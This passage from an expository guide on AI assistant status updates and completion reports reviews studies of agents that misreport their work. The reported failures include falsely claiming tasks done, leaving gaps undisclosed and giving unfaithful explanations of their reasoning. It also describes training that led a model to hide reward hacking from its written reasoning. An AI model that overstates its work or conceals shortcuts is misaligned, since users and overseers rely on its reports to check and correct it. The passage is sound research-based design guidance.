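The colour is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. After each action, a model compares screenshots from before and after to check whether the result matches the user's request or the agent's current goal. The window turns yellow only after more than three errors in a row, and red, which pauses the agent, after more than eight. A single action judged wrong between correct ones would therefore leave the window green. Chang and colleagues didn't test the colour and the replay separately, so the replay, rather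 than the colour, may have exposed many of the planted errors.

The window would also stay green if the assistant moved the wrong Sam's meeting without triggering an error, so the user still needs the name and date in words.

### Waiting time and apparent effort

Status updates inform users, but they also show effort, and people tend to value results more when they can see the effort behind them. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that showed it was working to one that returned identical results instantly.

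In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found a related effect from delay alone. They had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the model's first word appeared, during which the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19).

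These differences are small, and latency had no significant effect on trust or on how many prompts people sent. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 45 percent said it made little or no difference, and 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Others suspected a fault, especially after 20 seconds, and one wondered whether their internet connection had dropped. Because users can read a silent wait as either careful work or a fault, an update that names the current step leaves them less to guess.

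This research offers another explanation for the in-car results. An assistant that reports a new step every five seconds looks busy as well as informative, and ratings may have risen partly because it looked busy.

In some settings, visible work does improve the result. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2017), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, studied food service in which customers and staff could see each other. Customers reported 22.2 percent higher quality, and throughput times fell by 19.2 percent. Staff who could see customers felt their work was more appreciated. Software such as a calendar tool doesn't perform better when someone watches it, so showing its work improves only the user's impression of the service.

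A builder could exploit this by adding a pause or inventing steps such as "Comparing everyone's schedules". Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow some responses, but warn that a staged pause can make users credit a system with reasoning it hasn't done. For an assistant that acts on people's behalf, the warning is more persuasive, because an invented pause may raise users' trust in an interpretation without making it more likely to be right.

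The one-minute hold on the email differs from other delays because it gives the user time to cancel. The update should state that purpose so that the user doesn't mistake the hold for slow software or careful thought.

### How often, in what detail and where

The formula for expected loss helps decide whether to send another update. Each update takes effort *s* to read and raises the probability of a correction, *c*, by Δ*c*. While the email is on hold, cancelling it causes almost no loss, so another update is worthwhile if *eH*Δ*c* is greater than *s*. With *e* = 0.1, *H* = 40 and *s* = 0.1 for a one-line message, the update has to raise *c* by more than 2.5 percentage points. "The email goes to the 8 people on the project list" could easily do that for a user who meant the department. A second "Still working" can't, although it may reassure someone who fears that the system has crashed.

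Updates should therefore follow changes in the work, with a minimum and maximum time between them. The five-second interval in the in-car study matched the average length of a step in the team's working assistant. It did better than silence, but the study didn't compare it with three seconds or ten. According to an old usability guideline, a waiting user's attention lasts about ten seconds, so a longer step needs an interim update, such as "Still checking Sam Ortiz's calendar (15 seconds so far)". The assistant should show elapsed time rather than a forecast, because when Pu and colleagues had an LLM predict the length of each wait, its predictions were inaccurate and tended to be too long.

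These rules are a reasonable starting point. The studies support the middle row best, and the exact boundaries are a matter of judgement.

| Length of the work | When to send an update | Where to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | Not at all, unless an action is about to become final | In the conversation |
| 5 seconds to a minute | Within 5 seconds, then when a step ends or something becomes final | In the conversation, or by voice if the user's eyes are busy |
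| Over a minute | Whenever the current step changes, plus an alert for a question, a failure, an action about to become final, or the end | On a status line that stays visible, with alerts wherever the user is |

The amount of detail should depend on what the user could still lose. A reversible step needs only a few words, and the user can tap for the rest. An update about an email should give the recipients, the date in the message and the time left to cancel. Spoken updates should be short enough to follow without a screen, and users should be able to mute them. Muting shouldn't remove the warning before an irreversible action, but the warning can appear as a notification instead. It also makes sense to hold back routine updates while the user is typing, as Sidecar does with its suggestions.

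The alert matters most during the one-minute hold. Participants in the Sidecar study left the agent's tab during almost half of the waits with only the ordinary interface. If the countdown runs while the user is in another tab, the email will go out before they have seen who will receive it. The assistant should send the 14-second message as a notification and start the 60-second countdown only after the user opens it or returns to the tab. If the user doesn't come back, the email should stay in the drafts folder.

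## Checking status updates and completion reports against the record

A notification before the email is sent helps only if it is true. The in-car study used scripted updates, but an LLM that writes its own can misstate its progress, and a false update reads as smoothly as a true one.

### Four ways to misreport the work

Suppose the calendar tool moves the meeting after nine seconds and automatically notifies Sam Ortiz, and the email then waits a minute before going out. The assistant could misreport this work in four ways.

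| Failure | Message | What the log contains | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | "I moved your meeting with Sam Ortiz and emailed the project list." | Both actions, plus a notification to Sam Ortiz | Move the meeting back without explaining it to Sam |
| Stale stage | "Checking whether Friday is free. Nothing has changed yet." | A completed calendar change | Cancel the request and assume the meeting is still on Thursday |
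| Early claim of completion | "All done, and the team knows." | An email still on hold | Close the window without checking the recipients |
| Action never performed | "I emailed the project list." | No call to the mail tool | Assume the team has the new date |

If an assistant says too early that a task is finished, the claim may become true a minute later, but a report of an action it never performed stays false. Software can catch both errors, as well as a status update that names an out-of-date stage, by comparing the message with the log. Omissions take more judgement to assess because every useful summary leaves something out.

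### Reporting the current stage

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how accurately models report the stage of a task while working on it. They used τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as slow mobile data. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, to show whether it was still gathering information, was ready to act but had changed nothing, had changed something but not finished, or had finished.

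To find the correct tag, the researchers' software replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and read the environment's state. It read the model's tag only after that. Before the first change to the environment, the software couldn't tell from the state whether the agent needed more information or was ready to act, so it counted either tag as correct.

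Of the eleven models that did all the telecom tasks, four usually left out the tag. The table shows how often four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest, gave the correct tag.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

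The last two rows show scores after the researchers removed a JSON wrapper from the models' replies. gpt-6-astra wrapped every reply in JSON, and gpt-5.6-sol wrapped about a third of its replies. The researchers' program couldn't find the tags in wrapped replies, so it first scored gpt-6-astra at zero for every stage. Anyone building software that reads such tags would also need to remove the wrapper, or the software would miss correct reports.

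When the older models tagged a mid-task message wrong, they mostly named a stage that had already passed. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the readable wrong tags named a stage before the first change. In the rest, the models marked the task complete too early. Errors also tended to repeat within a conversation. In about two thirds of the conversations where gpt-4.1 or gpt-5.5 had at least two mid-task messages to tag, it got every mid-task tag wrong.

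Wang and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but the meaning of the tags may be part of the reason. An agent that has made one repair and is about to make another is "ready to act" in the ordinary sense, although the instructions reserved that tag for before any change. The same is true of an office assistant that has moved the meeting and is about to email the team. The conversations with only wrong mid-task tags were concentrated in tasks with several faults to repair, which fits this explanation.

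gpt-6-astra's errors after completion had a different pattern. It never reported completion at the 18 checkpoints where the task ended with a transfer to a human agent, or at the 42 where the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. At the other 75 it was right 65 times. The model may have taken "finished" to mean that the customer was satisfied, though the researchers identified confirmations only by keywords such as "works" and "thanks". This caution is probably less harmful than an early "done", but it could still lead a user to try to cancel an email that has already gone.

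### A controlled test and some attempted fixes

In ordinary benchmark conversations, researchers can't choose when the model has to report. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a test with 12 scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks. Their example, much like the request about Sam, is to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. The model reads a fixed history that stops at a chosen point, such as just after the calendar change, and writes the next turn. In that case, the model should say that the notification is still pending and end its turn with the matching tag.

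A model can fail by calling the next tool instead of reporting, leaving out the tag, formatting it wrongly or naming the wrong stage. The seven models in the main test reported correctly 0 to 34.5 percent of the time after the first step, and 54.4 to 97.9 percent of the time once the task was finished. The main scripts were in Chinese, but in English versions, all nine models tested also reported correctly less often before the task was finished than after.

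The models gave the wrong stage less often here than in the benchmark. More often, they left out the tag or went straight to the next tool call. Users can still learn what is happening from a reply without a tag, but not when the model makes a tool call instead of replying. In the running example, the assistant would start on the email without reporting that the meeting had moved.

The researchers tried several fixes:

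- **Stating the true stage in the prompt.** This did not generally close the gap, even though the model only had to copy the answer.
- **Adding a reminder at the end.** At the two points where the model could act or had just acted, missing reports fell from 25.4 to 16.6 percent of cases. Tool calls in place of reports stayed about as common (49.7 percent, against 48.1 before).
- **Turning on reasoning.** For the four models where the researchers could verify the setting, accuracy before completion changed by between −12.5 and +7.5 points. The gaps to be closed were 52 to 88 points.
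- **Asking about the stage separately.** The models answered correctly in 98 percent of 2,654 requests, although the correct answer was always that they still needed information.

When models had wrongly reported that a task was complete and were asked again, they repeated the mistake in all 820 follow-ups. An "Are you sure?" step is therefore a weak safeguard against false reports of completion.

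In another experiment, the researchers removed the tool for the second step and told the model that another system would handle it. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do. A builder who hands the email to a separate mail service creates similar conditions, and the user could read "Done" before anyone on the team has heard about the change.

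### What completion reports leave out

At the end of a task, the user often reads only the summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with execution logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. They measured omission as the share of logged actions that the report doesn't mention:

omission = 1 − (logged actions the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

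Suppose the log for the request about Sam contains eight actions: the assistant finds the meeting, reads its details, checks the user's Friday, checks Sam Ortiz's Friday, moves the meeting, looks up the project list, drafts the email and sends it. The report "I moved the meeting and emailed the project list" mentions two of the eight, so omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The average in the study was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out the other actions doesn't make a report false. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and few developers would want to read a list of all 59. The user in the example also loses nothing by not hearing about the six searches, checks and drafts.

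If the calendar tool also notified Sam Ortiz and the report left that out, the log would have nine actions and omission would rise only from 0.75 to 0.78, but the missing notification would matter more to the user than the other six omissions together. It therefore makes more sense for a builder to require the report to mention every action that changed something, reached another person or failed than to aim for a target percentage.

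Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured drift, which they call "narrative repair": whether a report resembles the agent's plan more than its actions. The calculation takes the longest series of the report's steps that also appears in the plan in the same order, and divides its length by the number of steps in the report. It then does the same for the log and subtracts:

drift = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

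Suppose the assistant plans to check the time, move the meeting and send the email, but the mail tool is down, so it saves a draft instead. If it reports "I moved the meeting and emailed the team", both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so drift is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. If it reports "I moved the meeting and saved a draft", one step is in the plan and both are in the log, so drift is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5.

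Among the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift was zero, and 38.7 percent had positive drift. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. When an agent abandoned most of its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

Some of this correlation follows from the formula. Drift can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, though a report could plausibly describe the planned email instead of the saved draft. The study also sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so a report that named the wrong Sam would not change the score.

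Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an LLM to judge whether the agent's log supported claims in its report that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When the researchers checked 99 of these claims by hand, they found support for 36 percent, while the LLM had accepted 67 percent. Because their measure failed this validation, they drew no conclusion about how often reports contained false claims. One report stated "All tests pass" although the agent had searched the test files but never run them. A builder who uses an LLM to compare reports with logs should also check a sample by hand, since a lenient judge will miss unsupported claims.

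### False claims in completion reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied false and unsupported claims in the same collection of sessions. It used annotations from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and counted only problems that developers visibly corrected. Yang, He and colleagues kept cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, and sorted 339 claims from these cases into four categories. The last column applies each category to the office assistant.

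| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Case from the study | Office equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent sent its code to the wrong repository | "The team knows", after the email went to the wrong list |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 to-do items, when there were 10 | "I emailed 10 people", when the list has 8 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component blamed for silence without a test that isolated it | "The email failed because the list is private", when the log shows only a timeout |
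| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version called healthy because of a check on the old one | "Sam has accepted", based on Sam's reply about Thursday |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because a claim can belong to more than one category. They cover errors that a user noticed and an agent acknowledged, so hard-to-spot errors may be under-represented.

Many of these reports described real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the code, but the changes hadn't reached the place the user had asked for. Software that checks only whether an upload succeeded would have approved the report. An office assistant therefore has to check that the mail tool returned a success code and that the recipients and date in the log match those in the intermediate representation.

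To estimate how often such claims occur, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports and compared them with the earlier conversation and tool records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent), and 100 of those reports contained two or more. The reports came from sessions that developers had agreed to share, so the rate may not apply to other agents or kinds of work.

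In the admitted cases, following up on a false report took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. This included correcting the report and completing or repairing the work.

The researchers then built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the records that precede it, and guidance based on the four categories. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, they compared FaithDetector with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

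| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 (accuracy averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one alarm in eleven was false. In one false alarm, the agent had reported that an installation created a certain file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't checked that it was there. The researchers had accepted the claim, which shows that people and software can apply different standards of evidence.

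This result is much better than that of the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, but the two studies used different models, claims and instructions. FaithDetector is a useful second check on long reports. For a meeting and an email, ordinary code can compare the few facts that matter.

### Rates from other kinds of evidence

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how agents report unfinished work. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and say what they had covered. The software counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this generous standard, agents left files unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent).

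In 409 of these incomplete runs the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 213 it didn't disclose the gap, which together make up 80.4 percent of the total. These omissions are more serious than omissions in ordinary summaries because the user had asked about coverage. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

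Admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest checking claims of success first.

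Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used an LLM to find descriptions of delegation failures, in which an agent did not handle a task as the user expected. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. In 679 failures, or 10.3 percent, the agent had misreported its own actions. In one account, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later discovered that one of them hadn't changed.

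They also showed examples of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. Misreported actions were among the failures these users considered severe but hard to notice. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, so they don't have to rely on the agent's report.

The percentages from these studies can't be compared directly, because each is a share of something different:

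| Rate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 37.24% contained an unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports from coding sessions |
| 69.3% overstated success | 339 claims that users challenged and agents admitted or corrected |
| 80.4% hid the gap or denied it | 774 file reviews that agents left incomplete |
| 10.3% misreported the agent's actions | 6,623 failures described on Reddit |

None of this evidence shows how often an office assistant will falsely report an email as sent. Most of it comes from coding, where tasks are longer and claims are harder to check. But the errors are common enough that a builder shouldn't let the model decide when to tell the user an email was sent.

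### Building messages from the execution log

The direct reply can take its values from the structured record, but an update also has to show what has happened since. For that, the software needs the result of each tool call as well as the call itself. A fixed table can then determine which words the assistant may use. For the email, it could look like this:

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
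| No call to the mail tool | "Not sent" |
| The email is on hold | "Waiting to send", with the time left |
| The call has started but returned no result | "Sending" |
| The server accepted the email for all eight addresses | "Sent to 8 people" |
| The server accepted it for six addresses and rejected two | "Sent to 6 people, 2 addresses rejected" |
| The server rejected the email | "Not sent", with the error returned |
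| The connection failed before a result arrived | "Unknown" |

"Sent" here means the server accepted the email. It doesn't mean anyone has received or read it, so "The team knows" isn't on the list. The calendar tool needs a similar table.

The assistant can then produce each message in six steps:

1. **Collect the evidence.** The software logs each call with its time, its object, the values the tool received and the result.
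2. **Determine the stage in code.** The work is complete only when every action in the intermediate representation has a successful result with matching values. Otherwise the software lists what remains.
3. **Choose the facts to report.** The completion report includes every change, every message to another person and every failure. Searches and checks can stay in the log.
4. **Let the model write the sentence.** It can choose the order and tone, but it can't change "waiting to send" to "sent". Code checks that the fixed words and values are intact.
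5. **Link each claim to its log entry.** Tapping "Sent to 8 people" shows the addresses, the time and the server's response. The software removes any claim that has no entry.
6. **Show missing evidence as unknown.** The assistant says what it can't confirm and what it will check next.

Step 4 leaves one gap. A model could keep every fixed value and still add "and everyone has confirmed", which a search for the required words wouldn't catch. Requiring the model to return each claim with the identifier of its log entry helps, but the model might attach a real identifier to a claim that the entry doesn't support. A plain template is safer for anything irreversible. A detector can check longer reports where templates would be too rigid.

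Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. An assistant can support "I moved the meeting" with a link to the tool call that moved it, but "You and Sam are both free" needs a link to the check of both calendars. If the log shows no such check, the assistant should check the calendars or leave that sentence out.

Suppose the connection drops while the assistant is sending the email. The server may have already accepted it, so trying again could send the team two copies. The assistant should check the Sent folder first. Until it finds out whether the email was sent, it could tell the user, "Your meeting with Sam Ortiz is now on Friday 11 December at 2 p.m. I don't know whether the email to the project list went out. I'm checking the Sent folder." It shouldn't report the email as sent just because the model is confident that it was.

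Tracking the stage in software also helps the assistant stop at the right time. Wang and colleagues replayed 336 earlier runs under two rules. When the model's tag controlled whether the run continued, 114 runs ended correctly, 62 stopped because the tag was missing, and 8 stopped too early. When the software derived the stage from recorded events, 164 ended correctly, and neither kind of wrong stop was possible. The remaining runs failed for other reasons.

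A status such as "done" must come from the results of the agent's actions, not from the fact that the model has stopped. Many products don't work this way. Wang and colleagues examined 17 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and found that 13 normally stop on a signal from the model, usually a reply without a tool call. In the coding agent OpenHands, such a reply sets the run's status to "finished" even if the agent has stopped in the middle of a task. A builder who copied that status into a completion report would then be telling users that an unfinished task was done, even though the status came from the software.

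### What the log can't establish

A success code shows only that one action succeeded at one moment. *AgentSWE* cautions that a completed log entry doesn't show that the work reached its intended state. Sam Ortiz might move the meeting again while the email is on hold, so the assistant should reread the calendar just before sending the email and again before reporting completion. The log may also omit a tool's default effects, such as automatic notifications, so the builder has to test for them.

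The log also cannot show whether the assistant understood the request. If the interpreter chose the wrong Sam, every check in the procedure will still pass, so the completion report should include the full name, the date and the mailing list even when the log confirms every action.

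## Explaining reasons when the model's account may be wrong

A user who reads "Sam Ortiz" in the completion report may ask why the assistant chose that Sam. Suppose it answers, "I took 'Sam' to mean Sam Ortiz because you meet Sam Ortiz most often." The user can check the log to see which Sam's meeting the assistant moved, and the calendar to see how often they meet each Sam. But as with any process explanation, neither record can confirm that the assistant chose Sam Ortiz for the reason it gave.

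Suppose the calendar lists 9 meetings with Sam Ortiz in the past 90 days and 2 with Sam Reed. The user does meet Sam Ortiz more often, but the model might have chosen Ortiz because Thursday's meeting came first in the list it received. Either cause would lead to the same calendar change, so the user can't tell from the change which one it was. The two causes could lead to different choices next month, when Sam Reed's meeting comes first in the list. A user who believed the explanation would expect the assistant to choose Ortiz again and might not check the name.

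### Reasons written before and after a choice

A post-hoc explanation is an account the model writes after making a choice, too late to influence it. A chain of thought is text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. It can influence the answer because everything a model writes becomes part of the input for its next word. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

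The text may not be a true account even though it comes first. A model could settle on Sam Ortiz as soon as it reads the calendar and still write a paragraph weighing both Sams.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that a model's account of its own output is just more output. The argument has four steps:

1. The model produces an output, such as the choice of Sam Ortiz.
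2. When the user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts one word after another until it has a text that fits the question.
3. A true account of the mechanism would have to draw on facts about the first run, such as the model's activations (the internal numbers it computed), its parameters or its training data.
4. If the second run has no access to those facts, its text can't reflect them.

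According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt may improve the answer, but the reasons still have no link to the mechanism that produced it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

Step 4 is the crucial one. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise without observing their own behaviour. When an LLM continues a conversation, it normally draws on internal values it computed for the earlier words, as well as on the words themselves. Experiments have to test whether it can turn those values into an accurate report of its earlier computation.

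In many office assistants, however, step 4 holds because of how the builder connected the modules. The interpreter decides which Sam the user meant, and a separate reply writer receives only the finished record. The reply writer receives none of the interpreter's activations, so any reason it gives for the choice is a guess based on facts the user could also look up.

### Whether models can report their internal states

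In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested step 4 by changing a model's activations and asking the model about them. To find the pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In the published example, the model mentioned the injection before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, so the report must have depended on its internal state.

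In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model did something closer to explaining a past choice. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had written it, though it didn't fit. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of the earlier output therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which Sarkar had argued was impossible.

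This is a real but narrow exception to the argument. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, that the injections are unlike anything in ordinary use, and that the models may have made up other details in their answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that models could detect earlier injections, but the signal was hidden and depended heavily on the prompt.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a claim like the one about frequent meetings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each customer had five random weights for features like ceiling height and floor area. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights. The researchers then worked out from each model's new choices which weights it was using, and separately asked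 it to state them.

The stated weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses about the weights can't explain the result. After training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Even then, the stated weights account for a little over half of the variation in the real ones (0.75² ≈ 0.56). An assistant this accurate would often be roughly right about what mattered in a choice, but a user couldn't rely on any single reason it gave.

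A model can also decide well while describing its reasons badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the test with Qwen3 models and measured them several times during training. Partway through, the largest model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Two smaller models learned to choose well, but their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the weights they were using, so they tended to state higher weights where the actual weights were lower.

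Atkinson and colleagues also looked inside 32 pairs of trained models. The models in each pair made similar choices, but one reported accurately and the other inaccurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate reporters, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports drew on some of the same internal information as the choices. The method requires full access to the model, and the researchers tested it only on this one kind of decision.

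Training a model to give correct reports about itself doesn't guarantee that the reports are based on its internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports produced models whose answers bypassed the state they were supposed to describe. Changing that state during training, so that the correct answer changed with it, fixed the problem in the paper's test setting.

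Other apparent successes turned out not to need privileged access. After writing a sentence, an LLM can name its own sampling temperature, a setting for how random its word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that a different model can work out the temperature at least as well from the same prompt and sentence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar. When models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, their judgments matched their own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

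*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable. Sarkar's "cannot" is therefore too strong as a general claim about LLMs. It is still good advice for someone designing an office assistant, because nobody has shown that a model can reliably report why it picked one Sam over another.

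### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found one mismatch between a model's explanation and its actual computation by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises it.

The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated that the sum was somewhere in the nineties, and the other computed the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Combining the two results gives 95.

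When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. That method is correct and gives the same answer, so a user could find no error in the sum or the explanation. The researchers could tell that the model had used a different method only by examining its internal computation.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. The same could easily happen with the meeting. A human assistant might say "Because you meet Sam Ortiz most often", so a model trained on human writing is likely to say it too, whatever led to the choice.

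Builders can't run this check on every message. Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation, and understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Researchers therefore also use an easier test that needs only the model's text.

### Planting a hint

The test works by giving the model a reason that the researchers already know about. They ask a multiple-choice question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason. The score is the share of switches for which it does.

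*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed using a hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Disclosure rates in those cases ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended heavily on the kind of hint but only weakly on model size.

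| What the hint told the model | Cases where it switched | Admitted in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

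The hint in the first row resembles a saved note in an assistant's memory, such as "Last time, the user meant Sam Reed." If the result also holds for saved notes, they could often determine an assistant's choice without appearing in its explanation. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Most of what an office assistant reads in a calendar is helpful, so an assistant with this pattern would rarely mention the calendar entries that influenced its choices.

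The percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an admission. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 result. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Within Young's test, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint, found admissions in 69.7 percent of cases. A second method, which counted certain keywords and sent the remaining cases to three other models, found them in 82.6 percent. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 percent, probably because a model can mention the professor without admitting that the opinion decided its answer.

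Users often see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a user who reads only "The answer is B" doesn't learn about the hint.

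*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a note about Sam Reed might lead the model to look more closely at Wednesday's meeting, find a message about rescheduling it, and choose Reed because of the message. Reasoning that cites only the message would be incomplete, but it would accurately describe a step the model took. The paper also warns that a word search can mislead because reasoning can mention a hint that had no influence.

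This objection weakens the claim that reasoning without an admission must be invented, but it doesn't help the user much. If the note was wrong or out of date, the user needs to know about it, and an explanation that cites only the message would hide the note.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how Google found this out by accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A model in training may learn reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In one run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning.

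According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

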